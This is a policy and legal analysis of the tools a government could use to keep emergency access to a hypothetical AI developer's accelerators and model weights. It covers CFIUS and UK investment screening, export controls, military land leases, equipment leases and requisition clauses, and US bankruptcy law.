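Many leading AI companies would fail the test of private funding because investors are eager to buy their shares, though a struggling computing company might pass. The duty to sell makes shares a poor way to secure a right for five years or more.

The bill would not have stopped either the Intel or the US Steel arrangement. Intel's money came from other programmes, and the shares and warrants total just under 15 percent. The US Steel share involves almost no equity, so a limit on the size of a holding wouldn't restrain the power it carries.

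### Screening the buyer

A government without a golden share may still be able to stop a sale by screening the buyer. CFIUS can review a deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. It can also review some smaller investments in companies that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some purchases or leases of land near military sites. It can approve a deal on conditions, such as keeping work in the United States or giving only Americans access to certain systems. The president can block a deal, or undo a completed one, if there is credible evidence of a threat to national security and other laws are inadequate.

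A purchase of assets counts only if the assets amount to a business. A running cluster sold with its staff, customers and contracts normally would be a business, but a shipment of accelerators normally would not. An ordinary licence to use a model is also unlikely to count, even with a copy of the weights. The hypothetical developer's site is on military land, so a foreign company that took over the lease might need approval under the land rules.

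CFIUS has no power over a sale between two American owners with no foreign investor behind either. If an American investment firm bought the 40,000 accelerators and refused the call-up, national security officials could not use CFIUS to object. Antitrust officials might review the sale, but only for its effect on competition. However, if a company has already accepted conditions from CFIUS, as US Steel has, those conditions can restrict its later sales.

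The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 avoids this gap by covering buyers of any nationality. Buyers must notify the government before they acquire more than 25 percent of a company in certain sensitive fields, and a deal completed without the required approval is void. These fields include some kinds of AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. Officials should check the current definitions, because the original AI category covered only particular uses, such as cybersecurity and identifying people.

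The act also covers assets, including land, movable goods and information with economic value, such as trade secrets, software and algorithms, a description that fits model weights well. Parties to an asset deal generally do not have to notify the government, but ministers can call the deal in for review up to five years after it takes place, or within six months of learning about it, whichever is sooner. The act covers assets abroad only if they have a sufficient connection with the United Kingdom.

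Ministers can forbid a deal, reverse it or attach conditions that are necessary and proportionate to a security risk. They first blocked a deal under the act in July 2022, when the University of Manchester planned to license vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. That November they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of a chip plant in Wales that it had taken over the year before. Ministers could plausibly require the buyer of a British cluster to take on a call-up contract, but they would have to show that the sale itself created a risk. This would be easier if the buyer had already refused the contract.

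| Deal | CFIUS | UK act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's shares, domestic buyer | No | Yes, if it raises a security risk |
| Developer's shares, foreign buyer | Yes, if the buyer gains control or certain rights | Yes, if it raises a security risk |
| Running cluster, foreign buyer | Yes, as a business | Yes, if it raises a security risk |
| Accelerators alone, foreign buyer | Usually no | Yes, by call-in |
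| Copy or licence of weights, foreign buyer | Usually no | Yes, by call-in |

### Export rules on transferring weights

Export controls can cover a foreign sale of weights or chips that CFIUS would miss. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control on model weights, numbered 4E091. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), it applied to unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and required a licence to export them to any destination. The Commerce Department did not believe any existing model had reached that threshold.

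The Trump administration did not enforce the export control on advanced model weights, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In late 2026, therefore, no export control applies specifically to such weights as a class. Exporters must still observe embargoes and the general restrictions on dangerous users and uses.

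The Commerce Department can also write to a company and require a licence for named items, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a rule against military-intelligence uses. Treating a model, or access to it, as an export was new, and a company could challenge that interpretation. Officials who hear of a planned transfer of weights can send such a letter quickly, before anyone sends the file.

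A sale of weights between two American companies is not an export, although giving the buyer's foreign employees access to them may be one. Export control therefore has the same gap as CFIUS.

The November rule does more to follow chips to a new owner than it does to follow weights. A foreign data centre may need a licence before it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, less than a tenth of the hypothetical reserve. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. The duty falls on whoever owns or operates the chips at the time, an effect that a private contract lacks. But the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing power was not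 an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that the rule may exceed the authority Congress has given.

### The case against golden shares

A golden share can fill the gap in domestic sales, but it may lower the price the owners receive. A buyer will offer less for a company if officials can stop it from closing a site or selling the business later. If a veto took 5 percent off the value of a $2.3 billion site, the owners would lose $115 million, more than the state paid for the site's security features. Nippon agreed to pay nearly $15 billion for US Steel in 2023, before the government asked for a golden share, so the deal is poor evidence that the effect on price is small.

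A stronger objection is that officials could use these rights for political ends. The US Steel charter covers pay and prices as well as plants, and it names a politician. Techdirt treats it as personal control over a company and quotes the trade analyst Scott Lincicome, who argues that the US military gets no steel from US Steel. According to Spotlight PA (2025), the White House replied that the share belongs to "whoever the president is", but the charter's wording contradicts this. Cooley and colleagues also warn that imposing a perpetual veto on a buyer from an allied country will make other investors uncertain. An AI developer would have particular reason to worry if officials could make their consent to a sale depend on changes to how its model answers political questions.

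The European Court of Justice has limited such powers. In 2002 it ruled against a French golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, which required ministers' approval for large shareholdings. The court accepted that France could protect its oil supply in a crisis, but held that the share restricted the free movement of capital too much because investors could not tell when ministers would refuse approval. On the same day it upheld Belgian golden shares in two gas companies, because ministers could oppose only decisions about strategic assets such as pipelines, they had to act within strict time limits, and a court could review their reasons.

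Supporters of golden shares can reply that a veto over a few listed decisions interferes less than state ownership, and that it works before a sale, while damages come afterwards. The US Steel charter only partly fits that defence because its list is so broad. A clause for the hypothetical developer could follow the Belgian model:

> The developer and its subsidiaries must give the Secretary of Defense 30 days' notice before they sell or exclusively license the model weights, move them abroad, or sell any of the 8,000 reserved accelerators without replacing them. The secretary may object in writing within 21 days, but only if the recipient refuses to take on the call-up and escrow agreements or would endanger national security. If the secretary does not object, the transaction may proceed. A court may review any objection. This article expires when the call-up contract does.

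A buyer willing to take on both agreements would have little reason to offer less because of this clause, and the secretary could not use it to influence wages, prices or the model's answers. The developer's shareholders would have to approve the charter change. Nippon accepted the US Steel terms because it needed approval as a foreign buyer, but an American developer would need another reason to agree, such as the military lease or the $100 million.

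## Keeping the rights when land or machines are leased

The military would still be the hypothetical developer's landlord after a sale of the company or its chips, but the lease covers only land. If the developer also leased its chips, the state's right to use them would depend on the chips' owner and that owner's lenders.

### Federal land for data centres

Several US agencies have offered land to companies that build data centres:

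| Offer | Land | Term | Return to the government | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, five bases | 3,101 acres | Up to 50 years | Money, and first refusal on any on-site power | Opened October 2025 |
| Air Force, three Alaskan sites | About 4,700 acres | To be negotiated | Cash rent | Proposals due June 2026 |
| Army, Fort Bliss and Dugway | 2,585 acres | 50 years | A share of the computing capacity | Developers chosen for talks, March 2026 |
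| Army, nine bases | Varies | 25 years | Cash or services, to be negotiated | Proposals due January 2027 |
| Energy Department, Idaho | Up to 100,000 acres | Long-term, to be negotiated | To be negotiated | Opened September 2025 |

The acreage at the five bases comes from Breaking Defense, and the Alaskan figure comes from Jamison (2026), *Air Force Seeks Industry Partners for AI Data Center Development in Alaska*. AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers* gives the 50-year term. The Air Force can exceed that term if a longer lease promotes national defence, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Lease Of Space For AI Data Centers At Five Bases*.

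At the five bases, each project must cost at least $500 million and need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025) says the government may buy computing from these projects but has no obligation to. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says the data centres will mainly serve commercial customers and any military use would need a separate agreement. If a developer builds a power plant, the Air Force wants first refusal on its electricity during a grid outage, but it has not asked for emergency access to computing.

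The Army chose the investment firm Carlyle for a data centre project at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data centre company CyrusOne for one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah (Jamison, 2026, *Army Selects Carlyle, CyrusOne for Hyperscale Data Center Projects on Military Installations*). An Army spokesperson told Truthout that the Army would take part of the computing capacity instead of cash, and that the developers could sell the excess (*Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*).

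The Army will consider data centres in its nine-base offer only alongside power plants. It prefers data centres secure enough for classified work, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026). The 25-year term is half as long as the one at Fort Bliss, but still much longer than a chip's useful life.

It is unclear whether either service had signed a data centre lease by early December 2026. According to 李, in *以土地换算力*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the March selections were conditional and most of the newer sites had no formal contract by about August. Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, one of the five in the first offer, received no proposals by its final deadline of 29 May (Miller, in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*). In September the Army conditionally awarded leases at six other bases,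 but those were for power plants, according to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026).

The Energy Department offered its land at Idaho National Laboratory without a minimum project size, and expects to negotiate each lease with the applicants it selects (Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*). The law behind the military leases does not apply there, so the department has to use its own property powers, such as those in the Atomic Energy Act. As a result, a term from an Air Force lease might not appear in an Idaho one.

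### What the landlord can do

The military grants its leases under 10 U.S.C. 2667, which covers land that a service does not currently need but wants to keep. Under the U.S. Code's *Leases*, such a lease lasts no more than five years and the service can revoke it at any time. The secretary of the service can waive either term if that would promote national defence or be in the public interest. A company borrowing hundreds of millions of dollars for a data centre will normally need both waivers, because few lenders would finance a building that the landlord could reclaim at will.

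Section 2667 does not settle inspection, assignment or the ownership of buildings, so each lease has to. The Department of the Navy's *General Purpose Outlease* (2023), a 50-year lease prepared under the same law for a public hospital on Guam, shows the kind of terms a developer might get:

- Termination. The Navy can end the lease on 90 days' notice without a breach, but gives up that right once the tenant shows it has approval for financing. After a breach, the tenant normally has 60 days to put things right.
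- Inspection. Officials can enter on 24 hours' notice, or without notice in an emergency.
- Assignment. Once the hospital is running, the Navy may not unreasonably refuse a transfer needed for financing, but it alone decides whether the new tenant is a security threat.
- Lenders. The tenant's lender receives every default notice and can cure the breach itself. If the Navy ends the lease, the lender can ask for a replacement on the same terms.
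- Equipment. The tenant can pledge its equipment to a lender, and the Navy waives any claim to it under the lease.
- Buildings. When the lease ends, the Navy can take title to the buildings or make the tenant remove them.

If the state ended the hypothetical developer's lease on these terms, it would recover the land and could keep the building, with its power and cooling systems. The owner or lender would take the 40,000 accelerators. The state would not get the model either, because the developer could delete the weights from the site and continue running copies elsewhere. Any drive left behind would still belong to the developer and would probably be encrypted.

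Termination is also slow. The tenant could take 60 days to cure a breach, its lender another 60 to ask for a replacement lease, and the parties 30 more to sign it. The total is 150 days, longer than the 90-day call-up. The Navy can shorten the first period for security reasons, but that would not give it any accelerators.

The Guam lease also has an emergency clause. In a war or national emergency, the lease is subject to any right the government has to control or take over the site. The clause preserves powers that come from other laws but doesn't create new ones.

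A more useful model is the way the Navy made military use a condition of the lease. The hospital must have a helipad for military aircraft and leave 13.5 acres clear for a field hospital. If the tenant refuses the military access to these facilities, the Navy can end the lease. A lender or buyer that takes over the lease has to honour the same conditions. A data centre lease could treat the call-up in this way:

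> Throughout this lease, the tenant must keep one fifth of the site's computing capacity available to the state under a call-up contract. Anyone who takes over the lease or occupies the site accepts this duty. Every five years the parties renew the call-up contract at market rates, and an arbitrator settles any disagreement over price.

This would protect the state better than a stand-alone call-up contract if the company sold its cluster, because a buyer would have to accept the duty to keep the machines on the site. The duty would also last through several generations of chips. A buyer could still avoid it by moving the machines elsewhere, so the state would also need an agreement with the owner of the accelerators.

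### Rent paid in computing time

Section 2667 requires the tenant to pay at least fair market value for the land, in cash or in kind. Payment in kind can include services connected with activities on the site, which plausibly covers computing time. But land is cheap compared with accelerators. The Navy set the Guam rent at $9,136,000 for the first ten years on about 113 acres, or roughly $8,100 an acre each year. At that price, a 100-acre site would bring in about $810,000 a year, enough to rent only 37 accelerators full-time at $2.50 an hour. The state can ask for more than fair market value, but the developer will then be paying for something besides the land, such as quick access to power.

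The tenant can also pay in new industrial plant equipment, but only if the government gets title to it. If accelerators counted as such equipment, which is doubtful, the government could own some of the machines this way.

A section 2667 lease also may not commit the Defense Department to pay the tenant more than $500,000 a year, which would rent about 23 accelerators. But the standby fee for the hypothetical call-up is $17.5 million a year. The state should therefore put its payments in a separate procurement contract, and use the land lease only to require the tenant to keep that contract in force. Lawyers should check the wording, because a court might treat two closely linked documents as one.

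### When the developer leases its machines

A lessee can't give anyone else a stronger right to a machine than its own. Suppose the hypothetical developer leased its 40,000 accelerators from a finance company. It could promise the state 8,000 of them, but the finance company could still repossess all 40,000 if the developer missed its rent. The finance company's lender could also seize them if the finance company defaulted, even if the developer had paid every bill.

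The state therefore needs the consent of both the owner and the lender. In Anthropic's financing with Blackstone, it would also need Broadcom's consent, because Broadcom can take over the lease after a default.

The usual protection is a non-disturbance agreement, in which an owner or lender promises not to remove a user that complies with its own contract. GSA's *General Clauses* (2026), the standard terms for federal leases of building space, contain one. The government accepts that lenders' claims on the building rank ahead of its lease, but those claims may not harm its rights as long as it is not in default. If a lender forecloses and sells the building, the government becomes the buyer's tenant and the buyer takes on the landlord's duties.

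The landlord guarantees that existing lenders have agreed to this and must supply copies of their consents on demand. Officials should ask for the copies before signing. If the guarantee were false, the state could sue the landlord, but a lender that never agreed would not be bound.

For machines, the agreement has to cover more than possession. A lender that left 8,000 accelerators in place but let the power contract lapse would not have disturbed anyone's possession, but the machines would be useless. The lender should promise that, if it takes control, it will keep the block connected and supplied, and that any buyer will accept the call-up contract. The lender will want the state to pay for this, and to pay it the rent directly once the developer has defaulted.

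### Stepping in before repossession

A non-disturbance agreement protects the state after someone else has taken over the machines. A step-in right lets the state prevent the takeover by temporarily paying and performing in the tenant's place. The Guam lease gives the tenant's lender similar powers. The state could ask for the following sequence if the developer leased its accelerators, with rent due monthly in advance:

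| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer misses its rent. The owner notifies the developer, the state and the lender at the same time. |
| 10 | The developer's time to pay runs out, but the owner may not yet touch the reserved block. |
| 10 to 30 | The state inspects the machines and decides whether to step in. |
| 30 | If the state steps in, it pays the arrears on the block and the next month's rent. Otherwise the owner may repossess the machines. |
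| 30 to 210 | The state runs the block, or hires the developer's engineers or another company to do it. It can leave on 30 days' notice. |
| By 210 | A new tenant takes over the lease by novation, or the state returns the machines. |

Suppose the developer paid the owner $2.00 an hour for each accelerator. The arrears on 8,000 machines would be $11.5 million by day 30, and the state would then owe $384,000 a day, plus power and staff. If a single lease covered all 40,000 machines, the owner could demand $57.6 million in arrears before it let the state keep any of them. The reserved block should therefore have its own lease.

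An owner has good reason to resist long cure periods. Chips lose value quickly, and if the owner waits 30 days and the state then decides not to step in, the owner has also lost a month's rent. The state could offer to pay rent on the block from day 10 while it decides, which would cost up to $7.7 million. It would also need to agree with any guarantor, such as Broadcom, on which of them steps in first. Bankruptcy can interrupt this sequence, so the state should find out who will run the machines before the developer becomes insolvent.

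### How aircraft leases deal with requisition

Airlines lease many of their aircraft, so private owners have long had to decide who bears the loss if a government takes one. Terms vary, but a long lease commonly works as follows.

If a government requisitions the aircraft for use, the lease continues and the airline keeps paying rent. The airline receives the government's payment for that period, but the owner can claim the money if the airline is in default. The airline therefore bears the risk that the government pays late or too little. This suits the owner, which is often a finance company that relies on the rent to repay its own loans.

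A requisition for title usually counts as a total loss, as if the aircraft had crashed. The airline pays the owner a value fixed in the lease, minus any compensation the owner receives from the government. Rent stops once the owner has been paid. Many leases also treat a requisition for use as a total loss if it lasts beyond an agreed period or the end of the lease.

Owners also require insurance against government seizure, because ordinary aircraft policies exclude it. In 2022 Russia barred the export of hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft after Western sanctions ended their leases. Insurers disputed who should pay, and in June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that several leasing companies could recover under their war-risk cover. But war-risk policies often exclude seizure by the government of the country where the aircraft is registered. American leases therefore commonly allow insurance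 or an indemnity from the US government instead, especially for aircraft in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet.

Some airport leases divide the risk differently. In one hangar lease collected in Law Insider's *Federal Right to Reclaim*, the lease ends and the tenant stops paying rent if the federal government takes over the whole airport for more than 90 consecutive days during a war or national emergency. This is fairer to a tenant that has lost its premises, but it would worry a lender that depends on the rent. Another lease in the collection splits a government award between landlord and tenant according to how much of the period it covers falls before and after the lease expires.

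The aircraft model fits a cluster better, since chip owners also borrow against the rent. For the hypothetical developer's 8,000 accelerators, the clause could read:

> During a call-up or requisition for use, the lease continues and the developer pays the owner its normal rent. The state pays the developer, or the owner directly if the developer is in default. If the state keeps the machines for more than 180 consecutive days, or past the end of the lease, either the owner or the developer may treat them as taken for title. If the state takes title, the developer pays the owner the agreed value of the machines within 60 days, less any compensation the owner has received. Rent stops once this is paid. The agreed value falls every month under a schedule attached to the lease. The state's cover against hostile attack names the owner and the lender as the first to be paid.

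At a rent of $2.00 an hour, a full 90-day call-up would leave the developer $8.6 million to cover power and staff. If the developer had agreed to that rent when chips were expensive and the call-up rate had since fallen below $2.00, it would lose money on every hour of government use. It should therefore ask for a minimum call-up rate equal to its rent plus running costs.

Requisition for title could cost the developer more. Suppose the lease valued the block at $220 million, but a court set the market value at $180 million. The owner would receive $220 million, and the developer would have to pay the $40 million difference. A developer with little cash might not be able to, so the lender would probably ask the state to guarantee that amount, if Congress has authorised it to do so.

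### When the state is the tenant

The state can avoid depending on the developer's lease by leasing accelerators itself. Its position then depends partly on whether it leases particular machines or buys computing as a service. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, someone who leases goods in good faith and in the ordinary way from a company in that business generally takes them free of any security interest the company has given its lender. A customer that only sends work to a cloud provider is not leasing goods, so this rule would not help it.

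A lease of particular machines should list their serial numbers and require the owner to replace any that fail. Without a replacement clause, the state could keep its rights but only over broken or outdated chips. The ordinary-course rule is a weak basis for a reserve of 8,000 accelerators because a court might not regard a specially negotiated emergency contract as ordinary business, so the lender's written consent is safer.

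If the state leases the data hall and the machines separately, it needs protection under both leases. GSA's terms could let the state stay in the hall after the building's lender foreclosed, but another lender could still repossess the accelerators.

GSA's terms also let the government do the work itself and deduct the cost from the rent if the landlord fails to supply a service after notice and a reasonable time to cure. In a cluster, the government could bring in generators or pay a cooling contractor. The lease would have to give the government's engineers the passwords, drawings and spare parts beforehand, and shorten the cure period to hours, because accelerators overheat within minutes when cooling stops.

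## What bankruptcy law does to the state's rights

Suppose the hypothetical developer runs out of money two years into its five-year call-up contract. It owes $1 billion on its 40,000 accelerators, and the state can claim $60 million under the repayment clause if the machines go to a buyer who refuses the call-up. The developer files under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts or sells its business. Its managers normally stay in charge under court supervision. Everything the company owns, including its contract rights, becomes the bankruptcy estate, from which it pays creditors.

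Courts have little experience with bankrupt AI companies. The law firm Baker Donelson's alert *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* describes the June 2025 case of Builder.ai's parent company as the first prominent AI bankruptcy of the current cycle. That case was largely about alleged fraud and did little to settle how courts will treat model weights. Officials therefore have to reason from cases about other assets, such as radio licences and sportswear trademarks.

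### The automatic stay

The filing immediately triggers the automatic stay in section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code. Creditors may not sue for old debts, repossess collateral or take control of estate property without the court's permission. The stay also binds the government, so officials could not send engineers to take over the 8,000 reserved accelerators, and would need the court's permission to end the call-up contract. But the lender could not repossess the machines either, which gives the state time to negotiate.

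Section 362(b)(4) exempts a government from the automatic stay when it enforces its police and regulatory power, but not when it collects a money judgment. Courts usually ask whether the government is protecting the public or its own financial interest. Officials could enforce an export control on the weights, or ask a court to make the developer repair a dangerous security failure. They could not use the exception to collect the $60 million. They would also struggle to enforce the call-up contract under the exception, because the state signed it as a customer.

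The state may have an easy source of money if it still owes the developer a quarter's standby fee, about $4.4 million. It can withhold the payment and promptly ask the court to set it off against the state's claim. If an official pays the invoice first, the state loses that protection.

### Cancelling a licence over an unpaid debt

A government that also regulates the company may be tempted to threaten its licence, but the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc* (2003) limits that threat. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned radio licences and let small companies pay in instalments. NextWave won 63 licences for about $4.74 billion and another 27 for about $123 million. The FCC took a first lien on them, and under the terms of each licence, a missed payment would cancel it automatically.

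NextWave's 63 spectrum licences were worth less than $1 billion by the time the FCC issued them, according to the bankruptcy court. NextWave filed for Chapter 11 in June 1998 and stopped paying its creditors. It later offered to pay the remaining $4.3 billion it owed for them in a lump sum, but the FCC replied that the licences had already lapsed and that it would auction them again.

Section 525(a) forbids a government to revoke a licence "solely because" a bankrupt company has not paid a debt that bankruptcy can discharge. The FCC argued that it had cancelled for a regulatory reason and that timely payment was a licence condition rather than a debt. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments, holding that the agency's motive was irrelevant if non-payment had triggered the cancellation, and that an obligation to pay is a debt even when it is also a regulatory condition. Justice Breyer dissented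 because he thought Congress had meant only to stop governments from discriminating against companies for being bankrupt.

If the state had made a permit for the hypothetical site conditional on repaying the $60 million, it could not revoke the permit for non-payment. It could still revoke the permit if the developer had left the weights unguarded. A refusal to supply accelerators is harder to classify, because the code generally treats a broken promise as a debt if the breach gives someone a right to payment, and the repayment clause gives the state such a right. Section 525(a) covers permits, charters, franchises and "similar" grants, but its application to a military lease or a procurement contract is less certain.

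### Who pays in the first weeks

The site still costs money to run after the bankruptcy filing. At 60 megawatts it uses 43,200 megawatt-hours in 30 days, which would cost about $3.0 million at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour. If 100 engineers and guards cost an average of $25,000 a month each, they add $2.5 million. Another $500,000 for security and repairs brings the total to about $6 million.

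The bankrupt developer's estate owes the bills for cooling the chips and guarding the model weights, but its cash is often the lender's collateral. The developer then needs the lender's consent or a court order to spend that cash, and usually asks the court to approve a budget within days of filing for bankruptcy. The lender has good reason to pay for cooling, because overheated chips lose value, but less reason to pay for guarding the weights if it has no lien on them. Officials should therefore read the first budget and object if it leaves out security for the weights.

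Under section 366, a utility in a Chapter 11 case can cut off service if it has not received satisfactory assurance of payment within 30 days. The developer normally offers a deposit. A private power company on the site might argue that it is not a utility, or that its supply contract is a kind of energy trade that it may end when the developer goes bankrupt.

The court will usually let the company pay recent wages. Wages earned in the 180 days before the filing have priority over ordinary unsecured claims, but only up to $17,150 per employee, which may be less than a month's pay for a senior AI engineer. The code also restricts retention bonuses for executives, and rivals will meanwhile be trying to hire the engineers.

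A new lender can fund this period under section 364. The court may rank the loan ahead of other debts, and may put its lien ahead of an existing lender's if the existing lender has adequate protection. A state loan of $18 million would cover three months. Such lenders usually set conditions, and the state could require the developer to seek a buyer who accepts the call-up. The loan would be a cheap way to influence the case, but officials would need authority from Congress to make it.

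The state could instead pay for computing. Calling up all 8,000 accelerators for 30 days would bring in $14.4 million, more than twice the site's assumed costs. Officials can't do this merely to support the developer, because the contract requires an urgent defence need. They could, however, buy ordinary computing time at the same price.

To protect the weights while bidders examine the company, the court can keep trade secrets out of public filings, and the state can ask the court to let bidders test the model without receiving a copy. Baker Donelson warns that companies in distress have often cut security staff and spending, which makes it harder to show that their weights are still trade secrets. That would also hurt the state if it relied on a licence to those secrets.

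A bankrupt company may abandon property that is worthless or burdensome to the estate. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court refused to let a trustee abandon a contaminated waste-oil site in breach of laws protecting public health. Officials could make a similar argument about drives holding a dangerous model, but they would first need a law requiring the owner to guard the model.

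### Keeping or rejecting the call-up contract

Section 365 lets a bankrupt company assume or reject an executory contract, meaning one that neither side has finished performing. If the company assumes the contract, it must cure its defaults, show that it can perform in future, and accept the burdens along with the benefits. If it rejects the contract, it stops performing and owes damages. Courts normally accept the company's business judgment about which to choose.

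The developer can usually delay this choice until the court confirms a reorganisation plan, although the state can ask for an earlier deadline. Meanwhile, the state generally has to keep performing its side of the contract but cannot force the developer to supply the machines. *Demystification of Contracts in Bankruptcy* points out that the law can force the other party to stay bound to a bankrupt company.

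Rejection is most attractive when computing is scarce. If the market price is $4.95 an hour, a buyer will not want to promise 8,000 accelerators to the state at $2.50. If the price has fallen to $1.60, the contract is worth keeping, and the standby fee makes it more valuable. Computing companies are more likely to fail when prices are low, so the state has a reasonable chance of keeping its contract. The state is more likely to lose it when a company fails for some other reason during a shortage.

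A clause that ends the contract because the developer is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy is usually unenforceable under section 365(e). One exception covers contracts that the law makes non-transferable. It probably applies to federal procurement contracts, because the law generally bans transferring them.

Under section 365(c)(1), the restriction on transferring a government contract may even stop a bankrupt developer from keeping the contract. In *In re West Electronics* (1988), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that a bankrupt supplier could not keep, or "assume", an Air Force contract without the government's consent, even though the supplier did not propose to transfer it. Other courts allow the company to keep the contract if it will perform the work itself. Baker Donelson explains that the same split affects licences for AI models, so whether a company built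 on someone else's model can keep using it could depend on which court hears the case.

The split gives the state some leverage in the West Electronics court. If the developer needs the government's consent to keep its profitable contracts, officials can ask the developer to assume the call-up as well. They have no such leverage if the developer has no other government work it wants to keep.

The state is in a better position under the military lease. Under section 365(d), the developer must keep meeting its obligations as a tenant after the filing and has 120 days to assume the lease. The court can extend that period by 90 days. If the lease contains the call-up clause, a buyer who wants the site should have to accept the clause too. The developer might argue that the call-up is a separate bargain it can reject while keeping the land. The lease should therefore state that the military would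 not have granted it without the call-up.

### What a licensee of the weights keeps

Different rules apply if the state has a licence to the weights. In *Lubrizol Enterprises v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), a federal appeals court held that a bankrupt company could end a patent licence by rejecting it. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n), which protects licensees of patents, copyrights, trade secrets and some other intellectual property.

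After a rejection, the licensee can treat the licence as ended and claim damages, or keep its rights as they stood just before the filing. Skadden (2010) explains that those rights include any embodiment of the intellectual property. A file of weights could be an embodiment of a trade secret. The rights last for the rest of the contract and any extension the licensee is entitled to, according to Skadden. The House Judiciary Committee's *H.Rep. No. 100-1012* (1988) adds that an exclusive licence stays exclusive.

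The licensee takes the property "as is", without any right to future improvements, according to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Agrees to Address Uncertainty About Trademark Licenses in Bankruptcy Cases*. The state could keep running the version of the model it held on the day of the filing, but could not demand the next version, security patches or help from the developer's engineers.

The state would also have to pay every royalty in full, without deducting losses caused by the missing support. In *In re Prize Frize* (1994), a federal appeals court applied this rule to the whole fee for a french-fry vending machine licence. If the state pays the developer a single price of $20 million a year for a licence, hosting and support, it might have to keep paying $20 million for a copy without hosting or support. If the contract prices the licence at $5 million and the services at $15 million, the state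 should owe only the $5 million.

Section 365(n) probably covers licensed weights that are still trade secrets. According to Baker Donelson, it may not cover a service that only gives access to a model. An escrow agreement would give a customer of such a service a copy of the model to run, and section 365(n) also protects a licensee's rights under such supplementary agreements. The licence should begin when the parties sign, with use postponed until release. If it began only on release, the developer could argue that the state had no licence before the bankruptcy filing and so had no rights to keep.

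If the state pays royalties to use a model, a buyer of the weights and the bankrupt developer may both claim them. In a case reported on Justia, Schlumberger bought intellectual property from the bankrupt company CellNet but excluded the related licence agreements, then claimed the royalties under them. An appeals court let CellNet keep the royalties. The state should ask the court to name the recipient before paying either side.

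### Why a call-up is more fragile

Accelerators are not intellectual property, so section 365(n) gives the state no right to keep using them. But the difference between weights and machines is smaller than this suggests, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019). Tempnology, a sports clothing company, had licensed its trademarks to Mission. It went bankrupt in 2015 and rejected the contract. Section 365(n) does not cover trademarks, so Tempnology argued that Mission had lost the right to use them.

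The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. Rejection has the same effect as a breach of contract outside bankruptcy, and a company that breaches a contract cannot take back the rights it has already granted. The Court gave the example of a dealer that leases a photocopier to a law firm and promises to service it. If the dealer goes bankrupt and rejects the contract, it can stop servicing the copier, but the firm can keep the machine for the rest of the lease if it goes on paying.

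A state in the middle of a call-up is in a similar position to the law firm with the photocopier. It could argue that the developer had granted it the use of 8,000 accelerators and could not take them back before the 90 days were over. But the accelerators, unlike the photocopier, are in the developer's building, and the developer could stop supplying power, cooling and engineers. The right would be valuable only if the state could run the data hall itself.

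Before a call-up, the state has only the developer's promise to hand over machines on request. Outside bankruptcy, breaking that promise would normally lead to damages, so rejecting the contract in bankruptcy would too. The state could argue that the estate owns no more than the developer did, and that the developer's machines were already subject to the call-up. That argument has some force if the contract identifies particular machines, but less if it promises any 8,000 working machines.

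*Tempnology* left open the closely related question of whether an exclusive right to distribute products survives rejection. Mission had also held such a right for certain products, and the bankruptcy court ruled that no distribution rights remained after rejection, according to the First Circuit's *In re Tempnology* (2018). The Supreme Court did not review that ruling because Mission had given up the relevant argument. A call-up resembles exclusive distribution in one respect, since both restrict what the company does with goods it still owns.

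The state could also ask the court to order performance instead of damages, arguing that no other cluster could replace this one in time. The repayment clause weakens that request because it suggests the parties considered money an adequate substitute. The contract should say that repayment compensates the state only for the security features.

A state that rents 1,000 accelerators all year has a stronger case for keeping them, because it already has the use of them. Justice Sotomayor pointed out in *Tempnology* that special contract terms can change what survives a breach. The contract should say that the state may keep using any machines it already holds and may pay others to run them. The lender must also agree, because *Tempnology* does not put the state's lease ahead of an earlier lien.

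### Whether a rated order still binds the developer

If Title I of the Defense Production Act remains in force, the government could try to replace a rejected contract with a rated order. No leading case settles whether it could enforce the order against a bankrupt developer.

The government would argue that the duty comes from a statute, and that rejecting a contract does not release a company from the law. *Tempnology* supports this, because the Supreme Court noted that section 365 does not exempt debtors from the general legal burdens on property owners. Officials could also argue that the stay did not apply because their order was regulatory, since they were acting for national defence and would pay for the computing. In *Board of Governors v. MCorp Financial* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to make bankruptcy courts decide whether a regulator's action was legitimate before applying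 the stay's exception for regulatory action.

The developer's lender would reply that the government is buying a service, as any customer might. An accepted rated order creates a contract, which the developer could reject like any other. The lender could cite *NextWave*, where the Supreme Court expected Congress to state clearly any regulatory exceptions to bankruptcy law. The Defense Production Act has no such exception for rated orders. The order might also drive away paying customers and lower the price of the business.

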